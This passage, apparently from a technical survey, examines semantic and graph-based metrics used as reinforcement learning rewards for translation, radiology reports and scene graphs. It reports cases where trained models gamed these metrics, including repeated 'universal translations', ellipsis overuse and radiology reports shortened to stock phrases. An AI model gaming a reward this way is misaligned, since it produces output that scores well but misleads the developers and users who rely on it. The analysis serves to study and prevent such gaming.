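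The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Dividing by the two lengths removes the effect of length, so the cosine depends only on direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but the calculation is the same with two. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96.

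Which texts an encoder places close together depends on how it was trained. Contrastive training, a common method, uses pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as a sentence and its translation. It moves the vectors in each pair closer together and away from those of other sentences in the same batch. The developer then freezes the encoder and uses it to compute the reward.

BERTScore keeps a separate vector for each token. It scales every vector to length 1, so that multiplying two of them gives their cosine. For each reference token, it finds the most similar output token, and the average of these best matches is the recall. Precision is the same calculation starting from the output's tokens. With m reference vectors $x_i$ and k output vectors $\hat{x}_j$,

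$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \, x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_i \, x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j$$

BERTScore combines precision and recall into an F1, as ROUGE does. The fever example shows the benefit of matching vectors instead of words. If identical words match at 1, and "has" matches "is" and "no" matches "without" at 0.8, the correct paraphrase "the patient is without fever" gets an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.60 under ROUGE-1. But the false sentence "the patient has fever" scores even higher. If the best match for the missing "no" is 0.6, precision is 1, recall is 0.92 and F1 is 0.96. Losing one word in five lowers the average only slightly, even if it reverses the meaning. These values are illustrative, since real ones depend on the network and the context, but they show that a metric can give credit for paraphrase and still score a false sentence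 above a true one.

BERTScore also lacks the clipping that stops BLEU from rewarding repetition. Several output tokens can match the same reference token, so an output that repeats a good translation may keep both precision and recall high.

A third design is trained on human ratings. BLEURT feeds the output and the reference together into a network trained to predict the scores people gave. COMET works similarly but also takes the source sentence as input. Such metrics can learn that some words matter more than others, whereas BLEU gives every word the same weight. In principle, a network trained on enough rated examples could learn to penalize a missing "no" heavily.

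BARTScore needs no ratings. Instead, it uses a language model called BART to compute the probability of one text given the other. The score is the logarithm of this probability, so it is negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Metric | How it scores | Trained on human ratings | Texts it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Matches token embeddings | No | Output and reference |
| BARTScore | Probability of generating one text from the other | No | Output and reference, or output and source |
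| BLEURT | Predicts a human rating | Yes | Output and reference |
| COMET | Predicts a human rating | Yes | Output, reference and source |
| UniTE | Predicts a human rating | Yes | Output and reference, with or without the source |

### Six metrics as rewards for translation

Yan and colleagues tested these five metrics and BLEU under the same conditions, which makes theirs the clearest comparison of text metrics as rewards. They trained small models to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, using 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs per language pair. They first trained each model with ordinary next-word prediction, then used minimum risk training to optimize it for one metric at a time, with 12 candidate translations per sentence. For each run, they kept the version that scored highest on the optimized metric and measured how its scores on the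 other metrics had changed.

The table gives the results for English to German. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

| Optimized metric | Change in that metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, without source | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | +2.7% |
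| UniTE, with source | +21.7% | −39.1% | −15.3% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

The model trained with BLEURT as its reward scored well on that metric, but its most frequent output was a garbled German sentence saying that a hotel was well located and its staff helpful. The model produced this sentence 689 times on a test set of 3,003 unrelated sentences, and a version that differed by one capital letter another 386 times. Together they made up more than a third of its translations. BLEURT scores lie mostly between 0 and 1, and the hotel sentence scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such an output a universal translation because it scores well whatever the reference.

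BARTScore also had universal translations. The German–English model trained on it often produced only the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times, and one such string appeared 141 times. Training on BARTScore reduced BLEU by at least 98% in five of the six directions and by 8% in the sixth, Finnish to English. For translation out of English, the researchers used a version of BARTScore that compared the output with the source sentence, so only the three runs into English tested it as a measure of similarity to a reference.

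BLEURT's behaviour depended heavily on the direction of translation:

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Training steps to the best BLEURT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | 1,400 |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | 100 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | 550 |
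| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | 250 |

The three healthy runs on translation into English don't establish that BLEURT is safe as a reward, although a developer who had tried only those could reasonably have called it safe. They reached their best scores within 550 steps, while the two runs that collapsed kept reaching new best scores for thousands of steps. BLEURT may still have exploits for translation into English that training never reached. The two ruined models also had the largest gains in BLEURT, so an unusually large gain is a reason for suspicion.

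BERTScore was the most stable of the semantic metrics. Training on it changed BLEU by less than 2% in every direction and usually raised COMET slightly. However, BERTScore itself rose by less than 1% and peaked within 50 to 300 steps, so these runs were a weak test of it. They were an even weaker test of BLEU, which the researchers had already used to choose the starting models and which barely improved with further training.

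COMET offers better evidence of stability because its scores rose by 1.5% to 16.5% without a collapse. BLEU fell in all six translation directions, by 3% to 15%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models had moved towards translations close in meaning to the reference but worded differently. That would be the intended benefit of semantic metrics, but a modest loss of quality could produce the same scores, and the study included no human ratings to distinguish the two explanations. COMET's agreement with UniTE does little to resolve this, because both build on the same pre-trained network and may share its defects.

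### Why universal translations appeared and how to prevent them

Yan and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is bias in the data. The English–German training corpus contains many hotel reviews that praise the location, rooms and staff, so a translation model trained on it can easily produce such sentences. BLEURT's training data also comes partly from translation corpora, supplemented with a large amount of synthetic text, which may have led it to score similar sentences too highly. This explanation fits the hotel sentence well, but the researchers did not test it by retraining BLEURT without hotel reviews.

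Their second explanation is that BARTScore is based on a language model's probabilities, and such a metric tends to favour text that is easy to generate, such as repeated simple words. When the researchers rewarded only BARTScore's recall, the probability of the reference given the output, they instead found universal suffixes, which the model could add to a correct translation without lowering its score. As with surplus words under ROUGE recall, the reward did not penalise the added text.

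They then tried to repair the BLEURT run for English to German by adding information about individual words. One method mixed the BLEURT loss with the ordinary next-word loss, as Paulus and colleagues had done to keep a ROUGE-trained summarizer readable. The next-word loss heavily penalizes a model that answers every source sentence with the hotel remark. The best results came from giving the BLEURT loss a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 and the next-word loss the rest. BLEU and BERTScore then held steady, and the metrics trained on human ratings improved.

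The other method used a second metric to offset the first one's weakness. Rewarding BLEURT and BERTScore together largely preserved scores on the word-level metrics and raised COMET and UniTE scores. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, even though neither BLEURT nor COMET counts matching words. This suggests that a second metric can help simply by giving low scores to outputs that exploit the first.

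The researchers checked for repeated sentences by measuring the entropy of the outputs, which is higher when fewer sentences recur. The BLEURT model's entropy was 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 96 sentences. Both combinations reached 11.55 bits, the same as the human translations and practically the maximum for a test set of this size. The combinations had therefore removed this form of gaming, at least in the one direction tested. Optimizing BLEURT alone and stopping before the collapse improved the learned metrics more than the mixed loss did, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

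### Three causes of wrong scores

A learned metric can give bad text high scores for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Pang and colleagues distinguish three: errors in the human labels, misleading patterns that occur naturally in correctly labelled data, and outputs unlike anything in the training data. The earlier Sudoku classifier, which learned from mislabelled grids ending in 7, is an example of the first.

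A pattern in correctly labelled data can do similar damage. Pang and colleagues trained a network to predict whether each token in an English translation was free of errors, using translations in which experts had marked the faulty passages. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as correct, presumably because an ellipsis is rarely the error in a sentence. When the network's predictions were used as the reward for a Chinese–English translation model, more than three quarters of the model's translations came to contain ellipses. Its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. In another run, the model overused "conduct", inserting it where it made no sense. Banning one token would probably not have helped for long, since other tokens had the same advantage.

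The third cause, which statisticians call covariate shift, matters most for a metric that performs well in ordinary tests. In another Sudoku experiment, the classifier was trained only on grids that ended in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. As the generator trained, its average reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

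Pang and colleagues found the same problem in BLEURT when they used a smaller version of it to train a German–English translator. The test score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, which would normally count as a success. They then examined translations of sources longer than 180 tokens. Only 0.01% of the translations in BLEURT's rating data were that long, and only 58 of 247,157 had more than 40% repeated three-word sequences. Early in training, the highly repetitive translations of these long sources averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, while those with less than 20% repetition averaged 42.3. BLEURT did not penalize the repetition, and the translations became more repetitive as training went on. A stronger KL penalty did not remove the problem.

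This was translation into English, where Yan and colleagues had seen no collapse. The difference may come from the version of BLEURT, the data or the length of the texts. An average over a whole test set can hide gaming in one group of inputs, so developers should examine long outputs and other unusual groups separately.

The same shift can affect much larger policies. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's subtitle translations from those of Qwen2.5-7B. The reward model compared translation quality without a reference, with 99.5% accuracy. When they used it in GRPO, the reward kept rising, but the policy began translating lines that were not in the source. GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first and then deteriorated. The reward model had learned from the starting policy's mistakes and could not judge the new ones, so Li and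 colleagues repeatedly retrained it on the current policy's translations. They also trained it to predict BLEU, because training was unstable when it learned only to tell strong translations from weak ones.

### Whether semantic metrics reduced gaming

Gehrmann writes that semantic metrics significantly reduced reward hacking, because models no longer optimized for relevant words without fluent context. He cites three papers from 2018 and 2019. His claim is plausible for the failure that ROUGE caused in summarization, since a network trained on a lot of normal text should give a low score to a summary that ends in a string of fragments.

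The evidence from translation does not support the broader claim. BLEURT and BARTScore produced collapses at least as bad as any in the ROUGE experiments. The hotel sentence is almost the opposite of the old failure, because it is fairly coherent but unrelated to the source. BLEU can hardly be gamed this way, since a German remark about hotel staff shares almost no n-grams with the translation of a news sentence. Gehrmann also warns that both metrics and reward models pick up spurious correlations and become unreliable on rare inputs, so the disagreement is about how much the newer metrics helped, not whether they can be gamed. Semantic metrics appear to have reduced one kind of gaming while making another possible.

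### Embedding rewards in recent language models

More recent work has used embedding rewards with stronger language models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, taught Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They first trained it on 5,000 supervised examples so that it could produce usable Tibetan, then trained it with GRPO. The reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its output and the reference, after a threshold and rescaling, plus a bonus for staying in one language.

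Translation BLEU rose from 0.395 to 0.452, and headline ROUGE-L rose from 0.220 to 0.253. Neither metric was part of the reward, so the model had learned something more than how to please the encoder. Supervised training on all the data nevertheless did better on these measures, and in translation the difference was large:

| Task and training | BLEU or ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity | Preferred by GPT-5.2 | Chinese reading test |
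|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, supervised | 0.601 | 0.828 | 59.2% | 41.8 |
| Translation, embedding reward | 0.452 | 0.716 | 33.5% | 47.0 |
| Headlines, supervised | 0.310 | 0.650 | 35.1% | 44.2 |
| Headlines, embedding reward | 0.253 | 0.640 | 51.2% | 45.1 |

In translation, the supervised model scored higher than the model trained on embedding similarity, even on embedding similarity itself. The embedding reward worked better for headlines. GPT-5.2 preferred the embedding-trained model's headlines although they shared fewer words with the references, which makes sense because an article can have many good headlines.

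The last column measures how well the model kept its existing Chinese skills. Zhang and colleagues credit the semantic reward and GRPO's constrained updates for the better result. But the supervised runs also used a learning rate 40 times as high and three passes through the data instead of one. A supervised run with a lower learning rate or fewer passes might have preserved those skills equally well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

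The encoder handled both Tibetan and Chinese, and the researchers report that the policy often mixed the two when they left out the language bonus. They describe this as reward hacking, and such mixing is expected when a metric treats a word and its translation as nearly the same. Their ablation is less conclusive, because the run without the bonus also had BLEU in its reward and its final embedding similarity was only 0.23, compared with 0.72 for the full method. A policy that had gamed the encoder should have scored high. The bonus was clearly useful, but this run looks more like failed training than gaming.

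In *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*, Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2026) derived the reward from supervised data, using a weighted distance between the embeddings of the correct and generated answers. On a reasoning task, this matched reinforcement learning with access to the true rewards. Weights fitted to the task could emphasize the coordinates that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which ordinary cosine similarity cannot do. One task is too little evidence for replacing answer checkers in general, particularly where an exact check is easy to run.

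BERTScore fared worse in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to reconstruct a text from the internal state of a language model that has read it. The researchers sampled eight reconstructions per text, scored each against the original, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. To test how much of the content survived, they had a separate language model answer one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail, using only the reconstruction.

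| Reward | BERTScore F1 | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist answers | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail answers | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore slightly lowered both content scores. The drops are small enough to be noise, and BERTScore itself did not rise, so the policy was not gaming it. The results for the other two rewards are stronger evidence against BERTScore. Both rewards clearly improved the content while BERTScore fell, so BERTScore ranked the more informative models below the one they started from. The gist and detail scores come from the same procedure as those rewards, which somewhat favours models trained on them. However, training on gist also improved answers about details, and vice versa.

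### Why related but wrong answers score high

Embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words appear. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" appear in many of the same contexts, such as sentences about flights, rents and sports teams, so their vectors lie close together. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman et al., 2026) uses this pair to explain why embeddings can fail as a measure of correctness. The two are completely different answers to the question of where a meeting will take place, but they get a high similarity score because both are large American cities.

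Contrastive training does not necessarily correct this. If the other sentences in a batch are mostly about unrelated subjects, the encoder can separate them by topic alone, so training does little to teach it what distinguishes two answers on the same topic. COMET has a similar weakness, even though it was trained on human ratings. According to Yan and colleagues, Amrhein and Sennrich found it insensitive to numbers and named entities.

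Wang and colleagues encountered the problem while building a reward that needs no reference answer. A small language model reads a response and guesses the instruction that led to it, and the reward is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. They compared similarity measures by how often the resulting reward picked the best of four responses, which random choice would do 25% of the time. F1 over shared words picked the best response in 37.4% of cases, BERTScore in 36.1%, BLEU in 34.9%, and cosine similarity between whole-text embeddings in only 27.7%.

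They suggest that instructions are short and that their exact words matter. In one example, the real instruction asks for three causes of the French Revolution, while the guess asks for a general overview that concentrates on the causes. The two are close in meaning, but a good response to one would not be a good response to the other. The result probably understates what embeddings can do, because the vectors came from RoBERTa-Large, a general language model not built specifically to compare sentences. The experiment also only ranked finished responses and did not train a policy on each metric. Even so, BERTScore did not beat a simple word count, which is a good reason to try the simple metric first when a correct answer depends on a few exact terms.

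A developer can also keep a semantic reward and score the critical terms separately. Zhao and colleagues extracted the proper nouns and numbers from the original text and the reconstruction, then computed F1 over the two sets. In their example, the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", so they share one term and F1 is 0.4. Rewarding only gist and detail lowered the F1 score from 0.232 to 0.211. Giving F1 30% of the reward brought it back to 0.228, while gist fell from 0.341 to 0.334 and detail from 0.417 to 0.403. This method catches a wrong city or date with only small drops in gist and detail, but a sentence that names the right two people and reverses who sued whom would still get a perfect F1.

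## Rewarding overlap between graphs

A graph can record who sued whom, which an F1 score over names and numbers does not capture. Its nodes are entities, such as people, places or medical findings, and its edges are labeled, directed relations between them. An edge and its two nodes form a triple such as (Alice, sued, Bob), which differs from (Bob, sued, Alice). A graph reward measures the overlap between the sets of nodes or triples extracted from the output and the reference.

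### From text to graph

In some tasks the policy writes the graph as a structured list, which a program only has to parse. When the output is ordinary prose, a separate model called an extractor must first find the entities and relations. RadGraph is a well-known extractor for chest X-ray reports. Radiologists marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations in 500 reports, and the developers trained a language model to reproduce these annotations. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues turned this extractor into a reward in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022).

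RadGraph labels each entity as anatomy or as an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Its relations link an observation to the body part where it is located, an entity to another that it modifies, or an observation to another that it suggests. The labels help with negation, which word-overlap metrics handle badly. If the reference is "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) and the output is "pleural effusion", ROUGE-1 gives the false output an F1 of 0.80. In the graphs, "pleural" matches but "effusion" does not, because it is labelled absent in the reference and present in the output. An F1 over labelled entities is therefore 0.50.

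The extractor is also a second model that training can exploit. A policy can raise its reward by writing a more accurate report, or by writing text that the extractor labels as if it were accurate. RadGraph was trained on radiologists' reports, so nobody knows how well it labels text that no radiologist would write. This is the same covariate shift that Pang and colleagues found when BLEURT scored long, repetitive translations. The extractor also drops whatever its labels do not cover. A recommendation to repeat the scan in three months is neither anatomy nor an observation, so omitting it probably doesn't lower the reward.

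### Scoring two graphs

Let A be the set of triples in the output and B the set in the reference. The usual scores are

$$P = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where P is precision, R is recall and J is the Jaccard overlap, the share of all distinct triples that appear in both graphs. The same formulas work for nodes or edges. Suppose the reference contains five triples. One policy makes five guesses and gets three right, while another makes 50 guesses that include all five.

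| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 guesses, 3 right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 50 guesses, 5 right | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Recall scores the 50 guesses higher, although 45 of them are wrong. F1 and Jaccard overlap both score the careful output higher. These two metrics always rank outputs for the same reference in the same order, because J = F1/(2 − F1), which rises with F1. But they space the scores differently, which affects the size of GRPO's advantages.

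Graph edit distance takes a different approach. It is the cost of the cheapest series of edits that turns one graph into the other:

$$\text{GED}(G_1, G_2) = \min_{(e_1, \ldots, e_k)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} c(e_i)$$

Each edit $e_i$ adds, deletes or relabels a node or an edge and carries a penalty $c(e_i)$. The distance gives partial credit for near misses, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all graphs. The hard part is deciding which node of one graph corresponds to which node of the other. Two graphs of ten nodes have 3.6 million complete pairings. A training run that scores thousands of outputs rarely has time to compute the exact distance.

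If node names show which nodes correspond, it is enough to compare the graphs as sets. *GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Jaccard overlap rather than edit distance, partly because it is faster to compute. The policy reads a problem told as a story, such as planning a delivery route, writes down the graph it describes, and calls a solver program. An edge matches only if both endpoints and the weight are right. The reward is the score for the answer plus the Jaccard overlap, but malformed output gets a penalty instead.

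The trained policy reached an average accuracy of 95.76% on six kinds of problem, compared with 89.10% for supervised training. This comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the graph term and how much from the reward for correct answers. The setting is also unusually favourable because a program generated each story from a known graph, which makes the reference complete and exact. Human-annotated references are seldom as reliable.

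### Recall rewards for scene graphs

A scene graph lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them as triples, such as (man, riding, horse). Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models to write such graphs, using GRPO and rewards based on recall. They compared three versions of the reward, including Hard Recall and a relaxed version. Hard Recall counts a triple only if all three labels match the reference exactly and the box around each object has a Jaccard overlap of more than one half with its reference box, meaning that the area the two boxes share is more than half of the area they cover together. The relaxed version replaces exact label matches with the cosine similarity of embeddings.

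Soft Recall pairs predicted objects with reference objects one to one, according to their labels and positions. For a predicted triple whose subject s and object o have both found partners, it multiplies three cosine similarities, and it adds up the products:

$$R_{\text{edges}} = \frac{1}{|E_{\text{ref}}|} \sum_{(s,p,o)} \cos(s, s^*)\,\cos(p, p^*)\,\cos(o, o^*)$$

The starred terms come from the reference, and p is the relation. The object reward similarly divides by the number of objects in the reference. The pairing prevents the policy from earning credit twice for the same object, but none of the three versions penalizes surplus triples.

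The researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters on VG150, a standard collection of annotated images. Mean recall averages recall over relation types, so rare relations count as much as "on" or "has".

| Training | Invalid outputs | Recall | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.54% | 9.62% | 3.30% |
| Then Hard Recall | 0.08% | 23.75% | 11.43% |
| Then relaxed version | 0.02% | 24.05% | 9.61% |
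| Then Soft Recall | 0.06% | 21.92% | 5.61% |

Part of the improvement comes from valid formatting. Assuming invalid outputs scored zero, the supervised model's recall on its valid outputs was about 16%, so reinforcement learning also seems to have improved the graphs themselves. Training with Soft Recall as the reward produced half the mean recall of training with Hard Recall. Chen and colleagues attribute Hard Recall's advantage to its agreement with the evaluation metric. Partial credit may also contribute, because a policy that writes "on" where the reference has "riding" still earns some reward, and training therefore pushes it less toward the rarer word.

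Chen and colleagues do not report that their models padded graphs with guesses. However, they give no precision for triples, and their main test measures recall, so padding would have raised the test score along with the reward. Two results provide some indirect evidence against padding. A separate score for detected objects, which accounts for false detections, rose from 14.18 to 19.47 with Hard Recall. Doubling the maximum output length, which would have left room for more guesses, brought no further improvement. Neither result covers surplus relations between correctly detected objects. Recall is still a legitimate reward here because annotators leave out many true relations, and precision would penalize a policy for finding them. A developer who uses recall for this reason should limit the number of triples or check a sample of the surplus ones by hand.

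### Three rewards for radiology reports

Delbrouck and colleagues avoided the recall problem by computing F1. They defined three rewards, which differ in what an item must contain to match:

| Reward | Contents of one item |
|---|---|
| $RG_E$ | An entity and its label |
| $RG_{ER}$ | An entity, its label, and whether it has any relation |
| $RG_{\overline{ER}}$ | An entity, its label, one of its relations and the entity at the other end; entities without relations count with their label only |

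Suppose the reference mentions a small effusion and a large nodule, and the output mentions a large effusion and a small nodule. Both contain the same four entities with the same labels, and every entity takes part in a relation, so $RG_E$ and $RG_{ER}$ give the wrong report a perfect score. Only $RG_{\overline{ER}}$ also checks which entities each relation connects. It gives the report at most 0.5, because "small" and "large" modify the wrong findings.

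The researchers trained a small report generator on about 152,000 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. They started with next-word prediction, then used self-critical training on one of the rewards. The table includes two held-out metrics, which training did not optimize. CheXbert is a network that identifies which medical conditions a report mentions, and its F1 here covers five conditions.

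| Training | $RG_E$ | $RG_{ER}$ | $RG_{\overline{ER}}$ | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 23.0 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 44.8 | 10.5 |
| $RG_E$ | 36.8 | 32.5 | 21.5 | 59.4 | 11.4 |
| $RG_{ER}$ | 37.1 | 34.7 | 23.5 | 62.2 | 11.4 |
| $RG_{\overline{ER}}$ | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.8 | 51.4 | 11.6 |

All three rewards improved both held-out metrics, so the policy had learned more than how to score well with the extractor. Training on the strictest reward, $RG_{\overline{ER}}$, gave the best results only on that reward's own score and, narrowly, on BLEU-4. Its CheXbert F1 was nearly 11 points lower than with $RG_{ER}$. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that $RG_{\overline{ER}}$ is too restrictive, since a correct finding gets no credit if its relation or the entity at the other end differs from the reference. A score that catches more errors can thus be a worse reward, because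 it also rejects more good outputs.

### When the graph reward shortened the reports

Later work with a much stronger model had a worse outcome. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train copies of RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter chest X-ray model, on four different rewards. RadVLM had already had supervised training on over a million image–text pairs. GLEU is related to BLEU. RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1 with BERTScore and other measures, with weights chosen to agree with radiologists. None of the runs optimized GREEN, which uses a language model to identify matching findings and clinically significant errors.

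| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | ROUGE-L | GREEN | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 93 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 29.8 | 33.7 | 209 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 29.0 | 33.1 | 206 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 171 |

Training on RadGraph F1 raised that score by only 1.1 points. The reports shrank to less than half their length and every other score fell, which Gundersen and colleagues call strong signs of reward hacking. Training on the other three rewards improved RadGraph F1 by 4.9 to 6.8 points, even though GLEU and BERTScore extract no graph.

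The small gain is less surprising given that the researchers trained on a "complete" variant of RadGraph F1 but reported a "partial" one. These names probably correspond to $RG_{\overline{ER}}$ and $RG_{ER}$, so the score that training optimized may have risen more than the table shows. That would not change the conclusion, because the losses on the other metrics are large.

The paper does not explain why the reports became so short, but the formula for F1 suggests a reason. If a report has an F1 of F, adding one more item raises the expected score only if the item's probability of matching is greater than F/2. At an F1 of 0.2, the threshold is 10%. Even a correct finding may fall below that, because the strict variant counts a match only if the wording, label and relation all agree with the reference, and radiologists can describe a normal heart in many ways. If most findings fall below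 the threshold, the policy scores best by keeping a few stock phrases and leaving out the rest. This explanation fits the results, although no experiment has tested it directly.

A graph score can still be useful as part of a mixture, as in RadCliQ. A very short report may keep its RadGraph score but scores lower on BERTScore and on agreement of medical conditions, so the combined reward falls. Reports still became somewhat shorter under RadCliQ, from 207 to 171 characters, while GREEN improved by 3.6 points.

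### A jumble of keywords that outscores a readable report

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) describes a different weakness in the same metric. Its reference report says the lungs are clear, there is no effusion or pneumonia, the heart size is normal, and the bones are intact. One candidate says essentially the same in fluent English. The other begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no" and continues that way.

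| Candidate | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Readable report | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Jumbled keywords | 0.750 | 0.029 |

The jumble scores higher on RadGraph, probably because the extractor still finds entities in ungrammatical text and repeating an entity doesn't lower the score when the metric compares sets. The readable report probably also loses points for synonyms, such as "cardiac silhouette" for the heart, which don't match if the reference uses different terms. BLEU ranks the two correctly because clipping penalizes repetition and longer n-grams penalize broken word order.

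Guo and colleagues present this text as an illustration and do not say that any trained model produced it. It shows that the metric can reward such an output, but it doesn't show that training leads to one. Their comparison of rewards suggests that training did not do so in their case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MIMIC-CXR with either RadGraph F1 or BLEU-4 as the reward, and used CheXpert, an older program that labels 14 categories in a report, as an independent check.

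| Training | BLEU-4 | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 reward | 0.123 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 reward | 0.143 | 0.506 |

The model's BLEU score rose slightly, whereas it would have fallen sharply if the model had mostly written jumbled keywords. Periodic resets to the checkpoint with the best validation scores may have prevented such a drift. The RadGraph reward was harmless here but not very useful, and BLEU-4 improved the medical content more. Rewarding CheXpert F1 directly worked worst, because its scores varied so much between reports for the same image that training consistently collapsed early.

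BLEU's success is surprising because it is poor at detecting negation. Guo and colleagues found that BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 usually agreed on which sampled reports were better. Radiology reports are full of stock sentences, so a report with the right findings tends to share long runs of words with the reference. In their study and that of Gundersen and colleagues, an n-gram reward led to better medical scores than RadGraph F1 alone. Anyone who trains on BLEU or GLEU should still check separately for reversed findings, but the evidence no longer supports choosing a graph reward merely because it looks more clinical.

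### Rewarding a path through a knowledge graph

A graph can also guide a model's reasoning. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used a medical knowledge graph, a large database of triples about diseases, drugs and symptoms. A language model turned paths through this graph into multiple-choice questions, so each question came with the chain of facts needed to answer it. During training, a program compared the words in the policy's reasoning, T(r), with the words in the names of the path's entities, T(P):

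$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T(r) \cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}$$

$$R_{\text{path}} = \phi_{\text{rep}} \cdot \min\left(1.2 \cdot \text{coverage} + 0.3 \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\,|T(r) \cap T(P)| \ge 2\,\right],\ 1.5\right)$$

The factor $\phi_{\text{rep}}$ lowers the reward for repetitive text. The bonus of 0.3 is meant to require at least two entities from the path, so that a single chance mention receives a smaller reward. But the formula counts words, so one entity with a two-word name would be enough. The cap of 1.5 has no effect at these settings, since full coverage plus the bonus is exactly 1.5.

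The path reward is word recall over a list of entities. It ignores the relations between them and their order, and it doesn't penalize extra entities. A trace that lists every plausible disease and drug could get the maximum path reward without any reasoning. A separate term adds 0.1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with full coverage therefore scores 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a right answer that mentions none of the path's words. For any given trace, however, a right answer scores 1.1 more than a wrong one, so the total reward still favors correct answers.

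Kansal and Jha compared this with plain token overlap, measured as the Jaccard similarity between the policy's reasoning and a trace written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested both on Qwen3-8B without prior supervised training, combining each with a simple reward for correct answers. The untrained model's accuracy was 64.98%.

| Training examples | Correct answers only | With path reward | With token overlap |
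|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36% | 67.51% | 68.03% |
| 10,000 | 67.56% | 64.24% | 65.74% |
| 24,660 | 70.18% | 68.41% | 65.77% |

Token overlap worked better than the path reward with the two smaller training sets, but the path reward worked better with the largest. Rewarding only the answer beat both with all three sets. The path reward became useful after supervised training, which alone gave 70.86% accuracy. Reinforcement learning that mainly penalized wrong answers then raised accuracy to 79.54%, and adding the path reward raised it to 82.20%. When a simple reward for correct answers replaced the penalty, adding the path reward lowered accuracy to 68.03%.

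Kansal and Jha conclude that rewarding overlap with an expert's trace encourages models to imitate style, whereas the path reward encourages them to actually compose facts. Their experiments do not settle this, because no run after supervised training, the setting where the path reward worked, tested token overlap without the other similarity and style rewards. The gain of 2.7 points does suggest that naming the right entities helps, as long as wrong answers are heavily penalized.

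### Rewarding a graph for its use

All these rewards need a reference graph or path, and they favour graphs that match it even if another graph would serve equally well. *AutoGraph-R1* (Tsang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) does not use a reference graph. Its policy reads documents and writes a knowledge graph, which a question-answering system then searches. The reward measures how well the graph supports the search.

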